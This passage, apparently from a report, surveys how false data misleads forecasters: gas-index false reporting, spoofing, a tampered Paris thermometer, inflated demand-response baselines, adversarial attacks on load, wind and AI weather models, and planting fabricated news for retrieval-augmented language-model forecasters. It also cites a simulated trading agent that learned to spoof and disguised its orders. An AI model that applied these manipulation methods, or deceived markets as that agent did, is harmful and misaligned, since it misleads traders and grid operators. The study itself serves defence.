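A company that reports its own figures also has access at both times, but only to its own share of the data. If it holds 2 percent of a region's stored gas, overstating its stock by 10 percent raises the regional total by 0.2 percent. The same false report changes a forecast of the company's own stock far more. In the lending example, the borrower likewise supplies the whole record, which is one reason that attack needs so little access.

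## False reports and false orders in commodity and financial markets

A company that reports its own figures can falsify them without breaking into anyone's computer. Between about 2000 and 2002, traders at several US gas companies sent invented prices and volumes to the publishers of price indexes. These cases show that people can put false data into a market's records for years. The cases are weaker evidence of attacks on forecasters, because most of the traders seem to have wanted to change payments that depended on an index.

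### How a false report moves a gas index

The publishers of Gas Daily, Inside FERC and Natural Gas Intelligence collected prices and volumes from companies that traded gas, and used them to calculate a price for each of many pipeline hubs. *In the Matter of Dominion Resources, Inc*, a 2006 CFTC order against a large Virginia energy company, gives the best description of how traders could falsify this data. From at least December 2000 through November 2002, several Dominion traders sent false reports to these publications by telephone, e-mail and fax. Some of the trades they reported were fictitious. Others were real Dominion trades with a false price or volume, or real trades between other companies that the traders reported as their own.

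Each kind of report can move an index. Suppose, for example, that the publisher takes the volume-weighted average of ten trades at one hub. Each trade is for 10,000 units of gas, nine at $3.00 and one at $3.10.

| Report | Index price |
|---|---|
| Honest reports only | $3.010 |
| An invented trade of 20,000 units at $3.30 | $3.058 |
| The $3.10 trade, with its volume raised to 50,000 units | $3.036 |
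| The $3.10 trade, reported again by a company that took no part in it | $3.018 |

The invented trade moves the index furthest, but it may stand out because no real trade took place at $3.30. The other two reports use a price that somebody paid, so a publisher who looked only for unusual prices would miss them.

The more honest trades the publisher has, the less the invented trade moves the index. With a hundred trades in the same proportions, it would raise the index by 0.6 cents instead of 4.8, but many hubs had far fewer trades. FERC later set minimum levels of activity for indexes used in pipelines' official terms of service. According to the Energy Bar Association's *Report of the Natural Gas Regulation Committee*, a monthly index could qualify with an average of ten trades a month, and a daily index with five a day. Private contracts could refer to indexes with even fewer trades.

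Traders might correct a mistaken price on an exchange by trading against it, but nobody trades directly against a published average. To correct a false index, they would have to make real trades at the hub and report them.

### The order against Dominion

Dominion paid a $4.25 million penalty to settle the case without admitting or denying the CFTC's findings, which no court tested. The order gives no motive for the false reports and no estimate of how far they moved any index.

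According to the order, the reports could reach forecasters because futures traders consulted the indexes to judge where prices were heading. A higher price at a hub suggested stronger demand or weaker supply, and traders took that into account when trading futures on NYMEX.

The CFTC relied on section 9(a)(2) of the Commodity Exchange Act, the main federal law on futures trading. This section forbids anyone to knowingly send "false or misleading or knowingly inaccurate reports" about crops or markets that "affect or tend to affect the price" of a commodity in interstate commerce. Because of the words "tend to", a regulator doesn't have to show that the price moved. The regulator also doesn't have to prove that the sender made money or had a particular forecaster in mind. The order cites a 1970 case in which a court applied similar reasoning to false press releases about egg imports.

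The law also makes a company responsible for what its employees do as part of their jobs. Dominion was therefore liable for its traders' reports whether or not its senior managers knew about them.

### Other gas traders and their penalties

Dominion was one of many companies involved. In March 2003, FERC announced that five entities had admitted that their traders gave false information about gas trades. Over the five years to 2007, the CFTC acted against 55 companies and traders in the energy markets, according to its *Defendants Ordered to Pay $1.6 Million in Government's Attempted Manipulation Case* (2007). That total includes other offences, such as wash trades, which are sham trades that leave both sides' positions unchanged.

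The table lists some of the settlements. Except in the Dominion case, the periods are those in the CFTC's complaints.

| Traders' employer | Period of false reports | Civil penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Dominion | December 2000 to November 2002 | $4.25 million from the company |
| Enserco Energy, then Concord Energy | May 2000 to October 2002 | $800,000 from Concord, $450,000 and $350,000 from two individuals |
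| Shell's trading company, for Coral Energy | October 2001 to June 2002 | $1 million from five traders together |
| Mirant and Cinergy | January 2000 to late 2000 or early 2001 | $350,000 and $200,000 from two traders |
| CMS Field Services | January 2001 to October 2002 | $100,000 and $25,000 from two individuals |

The Mirant and Cinergy case has the strongest legal support because it also led to criminal convictions. Christopher McDonald of Mirant, Michael Whalen of Cinergy and a third trader pleaded guilty in June 2006 to conspiring to manipulate the price of a commodity. All three received three years' probation and a $5,000 fine, and two also served several months of home confinement. CFTC's *U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission Settles Natural Gas False Reporting* (2006) states that the criminal charges covered some of the same conduct as its own lawsuit. In that suit, the CFTC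 alleged that the traders invented prices, volumes and even trading partners to skew indexes in favour of their own positions.

The alleged cooperation between Mirant and Cinergy traders would make false reports harder to detect. A publisher can check an invented trade by asking the supposed buyer or seller, but that check can fail if traders at the two companies have agreed on the same story. In a June 2007 notice, the CFTC also alleged that a trader and a supply director at CMS Field Services coordinated a false report about one pipeline in July 2002.

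The Coral case gives the clearest account of a motive. The CFTC (2007) alleged that five traders sent dozens of false reports covering at least nine pipeline locations in the western United States. They allegedly used a regular e-mail to tell colleagues how to report prices in ways that would benefit their positions. If this is true, the colleagues treated false reporting as a routine part of the job, but the traders settled, so no court decided whether it was.

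In the Mirant, Cinergy and Coral cases, the traders allegedly aimed to help positions whose value depended on gas prices. A trader with such a position could profit from a distorted index even if every forecaster ignored it. The CFTC did not need to show that the traders also wanted to mislead futures traders, and its descriptions of the complaints do not mention such an aim. Misleading forecasters may have been only a side effect, but someone who wanted to mislead them could have sent the same reports.

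The false reporting also went on long enough to be profitable. Dominion's continued for almost two years, and the company paid its penalty nearly four years after the last false report the CFTC found. Buyers and sellers would have settled many monthly contracts in that time. Neither the order nor the notices estimate the traders' gains, so it is unknown whether the penalties exceeded the profits.

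The false reports' effect on the wider market is also difficult to estimate. FERC's staff investigated the western energy crisis of 2000 and 2001, when gas and electricity prices rose sharply in California. According to FERC's *Findings at a Glance* (2020), they concluded that manipulation of price indexes "apparently" caused part of the trouble in the gas market, and that gas prices then drove electricity prices. But the staff also blamed a shortage of supply, poor market design and inconsistent rules, and thought manipulation would have failed without these problems.

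Real trading also raised prices. FERC's *Price Manipulation in Western Markets* describes a single company whose rapid, high-volume trading substantially raised gas prices in California, where the market had fewer active traders than people assumed. Because this trading coincided with the false reports, the high prices alone are not enough to determine how much damage the reports did.

### The wrong storage figure of November 2004

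A mistake at Dominion better shows how strongly a market may react to one bad figure. Dominion ran the country's largest underground gas storage system and reported its stocks to EIA each week. On Monday, November 22, 2004, a clerical worker sent EIA a report from September instead of the new one. According to Dominion (2004), the old report showed about 30 billion cubic feet less gas than the company held.

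EIA reported at noon on Wednesday, the day before Thanksgiving, that national stocks had fallen by 49 billion cubic feet in a week, to 3,270 billion. *Natural gas prices surge ahead of holiday* (Fletcher, 2004) reported that the futures contract for December delivery rose by $1.18 that day, to $7.98. The rise was about 17 percent, or $11,800 on a standard contract of 10,000 million British thermal units.

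EIA later cut its estimate of the fall in gas stocks by 32 billion cubic feet, according to Federal Register (2005). The revised fall was about 17 billion cubic feet, a third of the original figure, because Dominion had reported too little gas.

The error was less than 1 percent of the nation's stored gas. It had such a large effect on the weekly figure because that figure is the difference between two much larger numbers:

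weekly change = this week's stock − last week's stock

An error of 30 billion in this week's stock makes the weekly change wrong by the same amount, however much gas is in storage. In a week when the true change is only 17 billion, a forecaster who uses the change as an input gets a figure almost three times the true one. A single false report is also awkward to hide, because if the company reports its stock correctly the following week, the next weekly change will be wrong by 30 billion in the other direction.

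The error may not have caused all of the $1.18 rise. Fletcher attributed the rise to the unexpectedly large fall in stocks, but it was also the December contract's last day of trading, when traders who don't want to take delivery have to close their positions. Analysts quoted in the same article noted that the price rose even though gas for immediate delivery was selling at a steep discount. This makes a sudden physical shortage unlikely to explain the rise, but it doesn't show what the price would have been with the correct figure.

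There is other evidence that traders react to news about storage. After investigating a rise in gas prices in late 2003, the CFTC attributed it to cold weather and to statements and projections about the amount of gas in storage.

The correction came too late for anyone whose December contract had already expired. On the day of publication, EIA asked Dominion to confirm its figures, and Dominion sent the correct report within 30 minutes. But EIA's policy was to publish revisions only in the next scheduled report, so the public did not see the new estimate until December 2, eight days after the original. In the meantime, Gas Daily asked Dominion about the figures, and an employee who did not know about the mix-up said they were correct.

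Another revision might not have aroused suspicion, because EIA had revised the previous week's data in 10 of 136 reports since May 2002. Some of these revisions followed changes in EIA's own methods, and only two of those based on new company data exceeded 15 billion cubic feet.

Dominion said that it had not benefited from knowing about the mistake, but FERC and the CFTC were still making inquiries when the company announced the error in December 2004. If Dominion's account is right, nobody wanted to mislead a forecaster or change a payment. The episode then shows only that a storage operator can send EIA a wrong figure large enough to change the national estimate, and that EIA may publish the estimate before anyone corrects the error.

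Most operators could not have caused such a large error so easily. A company with 100 billion cubic feet in storage would have to understate its stock by 30 percent to have the same effect. A deliberate attacker would also have to explain the figure afterwards, and could be held liable under the ban on knowingly false market reports if investigators found evidence of intent.

### Libor and the problem of judging an estimate

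The false gas reports described trades that investigators could compare with company records. Submissions for Libor, a benchmark interest rate, were harder to judge because they were estimates. Each day, a group of banks stated the rate at which they could borrow from other banks just before 11 a.m. Lenders and investors used the resulting rate and Euribor, a similar rate for the euro, to set payments on trillions of dollars of financial products, according to Associated Press' *5 traders jailed for rigging key interest rates have their convictions quashed* (2026).

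Suppose a bank could reasonably estimate its borrowing rate at anywhere from 2.01 to 2.04 percent. If its traders hold contracts that pay more when Libor is high, they may ask the employee who submits the estimate to choose 2.04. No loan has been invented, and even the bank's complete records might not show that 2.04 was wrong, so a prosecutor has to prove what the employee believed.

British prosecutors won nine convictions over Libor and Euribor, seven from juries and two from guilty pleas. In July 2025, the UK Supreme Court overturned the convictions of Tom Hayes and Carlo Palombo. 5SAH's *Supreme Court Judgment & Central Legal Errors* (2025) explains that the trial judges had told the juries that a submission influenced by trading interests was automatically not an honest or genuine estimate. The Supreme Court held that whether a submission was honest and genuine was a question of fact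 for the jury. According to Mondaq's *UK Supreme Court quashes LIBOR and EURIBOR convictions*, the court also rejected the idea that the law required a bank to submit the single cheapest rate at which it could borrow instead of choosing from a range.

The Court of Appeal overturned the other five jury convictions on October 7, 2026, and on October 9 it overturned that of Christian Bittar, who had pleaded guilty. The Serious Fraud Office's *Response to Supreme Court judgment* (2025), which the office has since updated, reports no change in the remaining case, that of Peter Johnson, who also pleaded guilty. The office judged Johnson's conviction safe in August 2025, but it had also judged Bittar's safe before the court overturned it.

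These rulings don't establish that the submissions were honest. The Supreme Court found ample evidence on which a properly directed jury could have convicted Hayes and Palombo, but the Serious Fraud Office decided against a retrial, partly because both had already served their sentences. In the United States, an appeals court reversed the convictions of two other Libor traders in January 2022 (UK Supreme Court, 2025).

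The Libor submissions in the British cases were allegedly meant to change payments rather than to mislead forecasters. If so, they were an attempt to manipulate an outcome, although anyone who later forecast interest rates from past values of Libor would also have used the biased figures. The banks had the access they needed because they supplied the estimates themselves, and their own traders stood to gain or lose money depending on the result.

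### Spoofing as false data

Spoofers come closer to attacking a forecaster directly. An exchange's order book lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. Many trading programs use it to predict the next small price change. If buyers want much more gas than sellers are offering, for example, the price is more likely to rise.

Suppose a program predicts the next price change, in cents, with this rule:

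predicted change = 2 × (B − S) ÷ (B + S)

B is the number of contracts that traders are offering to buy and S is the number they are offering to sell. If both are 100, the program predicts no price change. A spoofer who wants to sell places a false order to buy 300 contracts. B is now 400, so the program predicts a rise of 2 × 300 ÷ 500 = 1.2 cents. The program starts buying, and the spoofer sells to it at a higher price and cancels the false order. The spoofer can then place a large false order to sell, which pushes the price down, and buy the contracts back at the lower price.

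If the false order lets the spoofer sell ten gas contracts for one cent more, the gain is $1,000. The false order costs nothing as long as nobody accepts it. But if another trader sells the spoofer all 300 contracts and the price then falls by a cent, the spoofer loses $30,000. Spoofers can reduce this risk by cancelling quickly or by placing the false order further from the current price, where traders are less likely to accept it. However, a more distant order may also influence the forecast less.

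The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act made spoofing a crime in US commodity and futures markets, as *Detecting spoofing in high frequency trading using machine learning techniques* (2024) notes. In Chicago in 2015, Michael Coscia became the first trader convicted by a jury under the new law. In 2011, his programs had placed small orders that he wanted filled and large orders on the opposite side of the market, then cancelled the large orders within a fraction of a second. Once a small order was filled, the programs repeated the process with the sides reversed. The programmer testified that Coscia had wanted the large orders to act as decoys. Coscia received a three-year prison sentence, and an appeals court upheld his conviction in 2017.

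Coscia's case is the clearest of these examples of a data manipulation attack in a futures market. The jury found that he intended to cancel his orders and to defraud other traders. He could profit by briefly changing other traders' expectations, without moving an index or settlement value. At the speed he traded, many of those traders were probably computer programs. A program that checked its data feed against the exchange's records would have found no discrepancy.

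### How easily orders can mislead a price predictor

A court case can show that spoofing worked on some occasions, but researchers need to test a predictor to find out how often it might work. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Fabre and Challet, 2025) describes such a test on data from cryptocurrency exchanges. Fabre and Challet trained a neural network to estimate the probabilities of different price changes from recent orders. Its inputs reflected each new order's size and distance from the best current price.

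They then used the network to test whether someone placing a given large order could expect to profit from its effect on the price. They found that 31 percent of large orders could have been used this way.

That figure does not mean that 31 percent of the orders were attempts at spoofing, because the network cannot distinguish a large honest order from a large false one when it arrives. The two differ only in the trader's intention. The calculation also relies on the researchers' own predictor, and another program might react less, especially if it gives little weight to orders that have been on the book for only a moment. The orders were for cryptocurrencies, not futures, so the percentage may differ in a gas or oil market.

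Earlier researchers had designed false orders specifically to mislead machine-learning models. *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (2020) explains that an order stays on the book until somebody accepts or cancels it, so it affects several successive inputs to the model, and a trade may remove it before the attacker wants it gone. An attacker therefore cannot simply add a number to one entry in the order book. To account for this, the researchers built a simple market simulation that predicted the model's inputs after each false order. This is a stricter test than changing a file of past prices, because it limits the attacker to data that trading could produce.

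*Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) studied an attacker with easier access, who could alter the stream of market data on its way to a trading program. The attacker prepared a small pattern in advance from old data and used it to alter the stream. The same pattern misled three different stock-prediction models on data it had not been designed for, even when the attacker did not know the model. But a trader who can place orders on an exchange cannot normally edit another firm's data stream, so this result does not show that ordinary spoofing would work as well.

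A trading program may learn to spoof without being told to. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a simulation in which a program was told only to maximise its trading profit. It could place and cancel orders, and it discovered spoofing by trial and error. In another simulation, a program learned to spoof while making its orders look like those of a market maker, a trader who continually offers both to buy and to sell. Such a program would produce the same false signals as Coscia's, but a prosecutor might find it harder to prove that its owner intended to cancel the orders.

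## Tampering with the measurements behind electricity and weather forecasts

A gas trader could falsify a price by e-mail, while falsifying a temperature requires access to the thermometer, the air around it or the computer that stores its readings. That access may be easier to get than it sounds, because forecasts of weather and electricity demand depend on thousands of instruments in fields, on rooftops and beside roads, often with nobody nearby.

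For about a century, people have tried to corrupt weather records for money. In the 1920s, gamblers in St. Louis and other US cities bet on the temperatures printed in newspapers. Some offered government weather officials bribes of up to $1,000 to falsify the hourly record, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Weather betting is now a much larger business. In August 2026, trading in climate and weather contracts on Kalshi alone was on pace to reach $1.1 billion a year, according to *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026).

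### The Paris airport thermometer

In April 2026, the prediction market Polymarket offered daily bets on the highest temperature in Paris. It settled them using readings from a single sensor that the French weather service, Météo-France, ran at Charles de Gaulle airport.

*France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, reports that the sensor's reading suddenly rose to 22°C at about 7 p.m. on April 6, after an afternoon of about 18°C. A second spike followed on April 15. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the temperature had peaked at 18.8°C in the late afternoon and was falling when it jumped from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. Each spike became the official high for the day.

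One trader bet $119 on April 15 and made a profit of $21,398, NPR found. A contract paying $1 therefore cost about half a cent, implying a probability of roughly 1 in 180. The bet was 20 times the trader's usual size, and the trader later deleted the account. Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* (2026) puts the winnings from the two days at about $34,000. Press accounts of the first win differ, with Kennedy and colleagues reporting $14,000 and *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?* (Mealha, 2026) reporting almost €30,000.

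There is good evidence that something disturbed the sensor. No other weather station in the area recorded the April 15 spike, and local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. Météo-France sent technicians to inspect the station, then filed a complaint with the airport police. Météo-France cited "physical findings on one of our instruments" and its analysis of the data, but did not say what the technicians had found.

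The humidity readings also suggest that something heated the sensor. Warm air can hold more water vapour, so heating air without adding or removing water lowers its relative humidity. Heating it from 16.9°C to 21.9°C cuts relative humidity by about 27 percent, for example from 60 percent to 44. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who reported the anomaly, told Insurance Journal that humidity plunged at about the time of the spike. A hacker who changed only the temperature figure would not necessarily have produced that drop.

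The hairdryer is conjecture by weather enthusiasts and Polymarket users, who suggested on internet forums that someone had heated the sensor with a battery-powered hairdryer or a lighter. Newspapers repeated the idea. The sensor was beside a public road, according to Engadget, so a person with a hairdryer could probably have reached it. But no official has confirmed how anyone heated the sensor, or that the winning traders were involved.

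The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on May 4 and gave it to France's cybercrime police, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a July notice from ANJ, the French gambling regulator. The notice mentions no arrest, charge or cause, and says only that someone "may" have hacked the sensors.

### Why one short spike was enough

The daily high is unusually easy to manipulate because a single reading can determine it. On April 15, twelve minutes of readings 5°C above the true temperature raised the recorded high by 3.1°C. The same disturbance would have raised the day's average by at most 0.04°C. Whoever heated the sensor also needed to act only once, in the evening, when the day's true high was already known and the air was cooling.

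Even if the aim was only to win the bets, the false readings entered the weather record. A forecast that repeated the previous day's high would have been about 3°C too high the day after the second spike. The damage to long-term statistics is much smaller. Météo-France's *Fiche climatologique* (2026) gives 30-year averages and records for this station. If the true highs were 18°C and 18.8°C and both false readings stayed in the record, the false readings would raise the average April high for 2026 by about 0.24°C and a 30-year April average by less than 0.01°C.

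Pilots and air traffic controllers also rely on the station's readings during takeoffs and landings. Hallali's company uses the readings to certify insurance policies that pay out when the weather meets a set condition, which is why he was watching the station closely.

Members of Infoclimat, a French association of weather enthusiasts, flagged the first spike the same evening, but too late to affect the bets. Polymarket kept using the sensor for almost two more weeks, during which the second spike occurred, then switched to one at a different airport on April 19. Mealha reported that Polymarket did not cancel the contracts or refund the losing bets.

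### Rain gauges and crop insurance

A US case that ended in convictions involved a type of insurance, supported by the Department of Agriculture, that pays ranchers when rainfall is low. Ranchers don't have to show that any grass died. The insurer divides the country into squares, estimates the rainfall in each from nearby gauges, and compares it with the historical average for that square.

Suppose four gauges count equally toward the rainfall estimate for a square where two inches is normal, and all four record two inches. The index is 100 percent of normal, and the policy pays nothing. If someone covers one gauge so that it records no rain, the estimate falls to 1.5 inches and the index to 75 percent. A policy that insures rainfall up to 90 percent of normal then pays (90 − 75) ÷ 90, or one-sixth, of the insured amount, which is about $16,700 on a $100,000 policy.

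Federal prosecutors in Colorado charged two ranchers with conspiring to tamper with rain gauges in southeastern Colorado and western Kansas in 2016 and 2017. The conspirators covered the gauges, blocked them and cut their wires so that they recorded too little rain. Both men pleaded guilty and received prison sentences of a few months. Together they agreed to pay about $6.6 million in restitution and civil settlements.

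The ranchers, like the Paris bettors, would have profited even if nobody had made a forecast. But they falsified readings from many instruments across two states for months, and someone attacking a forecaster would need to do the same. A rain gauge that reads zero is also less suspicious than a thermometer that jumps by 5°C, because most days in a dry region have no rain.

### How electricity forecasters use measurements

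The load is the total amount of electricity customers are using at any moment. A grid operator has to match generation to the load almost exactly, and many power stations need hours to start, so the operator forecasts the load for each hour of the next day. Companies that supply households and factories make similar forecasts to decide how much electricity to buy in advance.

Most load forecasters use the time of day, the day of the week, recent load and the expected temperature. A simple model for a hot afternoon might be:

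load = 4,000 + 0.6 × load at the same hour yesterday + 80 × (temperature − 20)

Here load is in megawatts and temperature in degrees Celsius. If yesterday's load was 10,000 megawatts and the forecast temperature is 25°C, the model predicts 10,400 megawatts.

An attacker could try to change either input. A large factory that used an extra 30 megawatts yesterday would raise today's forecast by 18 megawatts, or less than 0.2 percent. A temperature input that is 3°C too high would raise it by 240 megawatts, or 2.3 percent. One customer therefore has little influence over a regional forecast, though the factory has far more over a forecast of its own use. A single temperature file may affect every customer in the region.

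### Paper mills and inflated baselines

Some grid operators pay customers to use less electricity when it is scarce, an arrangement called demand response. The operator can measure what a customer used, but not what the customer would have used without the payment. It therefore predicts normal use from past use, and this prediction is called the baseline:

payment = price × (baseline − actual use)

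A customer who deliberately uses extra electricity beforehand gets paid for a reduction that never happens. This is a data manipulation attack even though every meter reading is accurate.

A factory with its own generator can inflate its baseline especially cheaply. Suppose a paper mill needs 50 megawatts, makes 40 with its own generator and buys 10 from the grid. During the five days that set its baseline, it turns the generator down and buys 30 megawatts. It then goes back to buying 10 and collects payment for a "reduction" of 20 megawatts, even though it made the same amount of paper throughout.

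If grid electricity costs $30 more per megawatt-hour than the mill's own, buying an extra 20 megawatts for ten hours a day for five days costs $30,000. If the program pays $60 per megawatt-hour, the false reduction brings in $12,000 a day, so the mill recovers its costs in two and a half days. A large shift would be more expensive for the paper mill imagined by Alfeld and colleagues, because that mill's costs grow with the square of the change.

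FERC, the US energy regulator, accused two paper mills in Maine of this scheme. Rumford Paper Company and Lincoln Paper and Tissue both had generators on site, and in 2007 both joined a demand-response program run by New England's grid operator. According to FERC, each mill reduced its own generation while the operator was setting the mill's baseline, then returned to normal generation and claimed to have cut its use of grid electricity.

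The inflated baselines lasted because, under the program's rules, the operator excluded from the baseline calculation any day on which it had accepted a customer's offer to cut use. This avoided penalising customers for real reductions. By offering reductions at the lowest permitted price, the mills could expect the operator to accept their offers nearly every day. New readings then rarely entered the baseline, and a few days of extra purchases could pay off for months.

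FERC also pursued Rumford's consultant, Competitive Energy Services, and the firm's managing partner.

| Party | Civil penalty set in 2013 | Profits to repay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumford | $10 million | $2.84 million | Settled in March 2013 |
| Lincoln | $5 million | $379,000 | Contested, then settled |
| Competitive Energy Services | $7.5 million | $167,000 | Contested, then settled |
| The firm's managing partner | $1.25 million | None | Contested, then settled |

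Those who contested the penalties argued that they had followed the program's rules. In 2017, a federal court in Maine held that the consultant and its partner were entitled to an ordinary trial, not just a review of FERC's evidence. The case settled before trial, so no court decided whether the scheme was fraudulent.

The penalties came more than five years after the program started. With Rumford's figures, a company that would lose its $2.84 million profit and pay another $10 million if caught would still gain on average as long as its chance of being caught was below 22 percent.

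Disputes of this kind have continued. In January 2024, FERC approved settlements totalling nearly $67 million with the industrial gas company Linde and an Indiana utility over payments for reductions that the agency's staff considered false.

The mills' case meets all four premises of a practical attack. The party that stood to gain controlled the data, could afford a change large enough to move the forecast, and collected the money before anyone stopped it. But the forecast was a simple average set by the program's rules, and the operator had promised to pay according to it, whereas a trader who misleads a market forecaster has no guarantee of being paid.

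### Experiments on load and wind forecasts

An attacker who wants to move the forecast for a whole region has more to gain from tampering with the weather data. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Yize Chen, Yushi Tan and Baosen Zhang simulated an attacker who altered only the temperature forecasts that many load forecasters download from online services. The attacker could push the load forecast up or down without knowing the forecasting model or the layout of the grid.

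If a forecast of electricity demand is too low, the grid operator may start too few power stations and have to cut off some customers. If it is too high, the operator pays for stations it doesn't need. Chen, Tan and Zhang simulated both kinds of damage. They assumed that the attacker could alter the temperatures the operator downloads, which would require breaking into the weather service, the operator's computers or the connection between them, rather than just heating one thermometer.

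Attackers can also target records of past electricity demand, or load. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Load Forecasting Models under Data Integrity Attacks* (2018), Luo, Hong and Fang multiplied past load values by random factors, then used the corrupted record to build four kinds of model that forecast a year ahead. Support vector regression and ordinary linear regression withstood the changes best, but none of the models forecast well once the changes were large. Because the changes were random, this was a milder test than deliberate changes of the same size would have been.

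Wind farms are vulnerable to tampering with wind speed forecasts. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (2023), Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues attacked two neural networks, one that predicted the output of individual wind farms and one that predicted wind power output for all of Germany. They scored each network from 0 (very vulnerable) to 1 (very robust), based on how much accuracy it lost and how close its forecast came to the one the attacker wanted.

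| Forecaster | Robustness score under attack |
|---|---|
| Individual wind farms | Above 0.78 |
| All of Germany, ordinary training | Below 0.10 |
| All of Germany, trained on attacked examples | Above 0.46 |

Drawing on more data can make a national forecast more vulnerable if an attacker can alter the whole map of wind speeds, because each additional point is another value to change. Suppose a forecast depends on 1,000 points and each contributes 1 megawatt for every metre per second of wind. Changing one point by 0.1 metres per second moves the forecast by 0.1 megawatts. Changing all of them by the same amount moves it by 100 megawatts, although no single value looks odd.

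### AI weather models

Traditional weather forecasters use the laws of physics to calculate the future state of the atmosphere. Newer systems learn from decades of past weather instead. One of them, Google DeepMind's GenCast, starts from random noise and refines it in many steps into a plausible weather state 12 hours ahead. It then uses that state to generate the next one, so an error in the starting data can spread through the whole forecast, as in a recursive autoregressive model.

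Security researchers showed in 2025 that small changes to the observations can make such a model falsely predict hurricanes, heat waves and intense rainfall. The attack altered less than 0.1 percent of the measurements, about as much as an attacker could change by tampering with one weather satellite. Statistical tests could not distinguish the changes from natural noise.

The resulting forecast error might be modest when averaged over the whole world, but a false hurricane forecast could still cause an evacuation or move the price of gas. Gas traders watch hurricane forecasts because storms can shut down production and export terminals on the Gulf Coast.

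The attack is difficult despite the small percentage, because the attacker has to calculate the changes from a copy of the model and insert them in the right places before the forecast runs. Few people could alter a satellite's data. However, weather services combine data from nearly a hundred satellites operated by different countries, so a government that wanted to mislead others might already control one.

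### What protects a measurement

Outsiders can check a measurement in ways they cannot check a private gas trade. If someone heats a thermometer, its reading will not match those of any other thermometers nearby, and it may also be inconsistent with the reading from the humidity sensor beside it.

Weather services make this comparison automatically. In a process called data assimilation, they combine each new observation with what a physical model expected, giving more weight to whichever is usually more accurate:

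estimate = expected value + K × (observation − expected value)

K is a number between 0 and 1. If the model and a thermometer typically err by the same amount, K is 0.5. Suppose both typically err by 1°C and the model predicted 16.9°C at the Paris airport. A reading of 21.9°C is 5°C above the prediction, about 3.5 times the typical gap between model and thermometer, and many quality checks would reject it. A reading that was 1°C too high would probably pass and raise the estimate by 0.5°C.

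Adding stations makes a small falsification less effective, unless the attacker can tamper with all of them. With four equally good stations measuring the same air, K for their average rises to 0.8.

| Stations in the area | Stations the attacker raises by 1°C | Error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5°C |
| 4 | 1 | 0.2°C |
| 4 | 4 | 0.8°C |

An attacker who controls four weather stations does more damage than one who controls a single station, because the weather service trusts four matching readings more than one. Heating the sensors at four sites with hairdryers at the same time would be difficult, but altering four feeds in a shared computer system may take no more work than altering one.

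Some newer forecasting systems may lose part of this protection. Researchers at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts are exploring AI models that forecast directly from raw observations, without the assimilation step. Thorough human checks can take hours or days, which may be too slow for forecasts that have to go out on schedule.

Electricity grids have an even stricter check, because the power flowing into a junction must equal the power flowing out. If meters on two incoming lines read 40 and 60 megawatts, the meter on the outgoing line should read 100. If an attacker raises the first reading to 50, the operator can see from the 10-megawatt mismatch that a meter is wrong. But if the attacker also raises the outgoing reading to 110, the mismatch disappears. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) shows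 more generally that an attacker who knows the layout of the grid and controls enough meters can choose false readings that obey the same physical equations as true ones, so the standard test for bad data does not detect them.

None of these checks would have exposed the Maine paper mills' scheme. The mills actually drew the extra electricity, so their meter readings were consistent with those from every other meter on the grid. To find the scheme, an investigator had to ask why each mill had turned down its own generator during the few days that set its baseline.

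## Forecasters that read news and polls

An attacker may only have to publish an article to mislead a forecaster that reads news, whereas the Maine paper mills had to buy real electricity to change the record that set their baselines. Language models now use news to forecast elections, economic figures and share prices, and two studies from 2026 measured how far false articles can move these forecasts. Election forecasters who rely on polls have a similar weakness, because many polls take answers from anyone who signs up online.

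### From a question to a probability

A retrieval-augmented forecaster is a language model that searches for news or documents and forecasts from what it finds. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, built an early one for yes-or-no questions, such as whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off before May 1, 2023. It works in five steps:

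1. A model breaks the question into smaller ones and writes search queries for them.
2. News search services return articles that match the queries.
3. A model rates each article's relevance from its title and first 250 words, and the system drops those with low ratings.
4. A model summarises the remaining articles, and the system keeps the 15 most relevant summaries.
5. Two models make three forecasts each from these summaries, and the system combines the six into one probability with an average that leaves out extreme values.

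Researchers usually grade such forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. The system scored 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the combined forecasts of people on forecasting websites.

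Newer systems search much more. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which several language model agents research the question separately. Each agent chooses its own searches and can follow up on what it finds. A supervisor agent then looks for disagreements among the agents and runs more searches to resolve them. On one standard set of questions, the system did about as well as superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record.

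Search accounts for much of that skill. When the system had no access to the market's price, search improved its Brier score on prediction-market questions from 0.116 to 0.085. A forecaster who turned off search to avoid false news would therefore lose a lot of accuracy.

A forecaster of this kind uses whatever its searches return as its historical data. News search services collect articles from thousands of websites, including paid press-release wires, and almost anyone can publish on some of them. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) cites two false announcements that reached channels traders follow. In 2015, someone filed a false takeover offer for the cosmetics company Avon with the US securities regulator, and Avon's shares rose 20 percent. In 2021, a false press release announced a partnership between Walmart and the cryptocurrency Litecoin, and Litecoin rose about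 30 percent before Walmart denied the story.

### False articles among 17 million real ones

*The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) tested the attack on 500 questions whose answers were already known. Lu and Zhang collected 17.4 million news articles and let the forecasters see only those that a web crawler had saved before each forecast's date. The attacker could add articles but could not see the forecaster's searches or alter its model. A small language model wrote the false articles.

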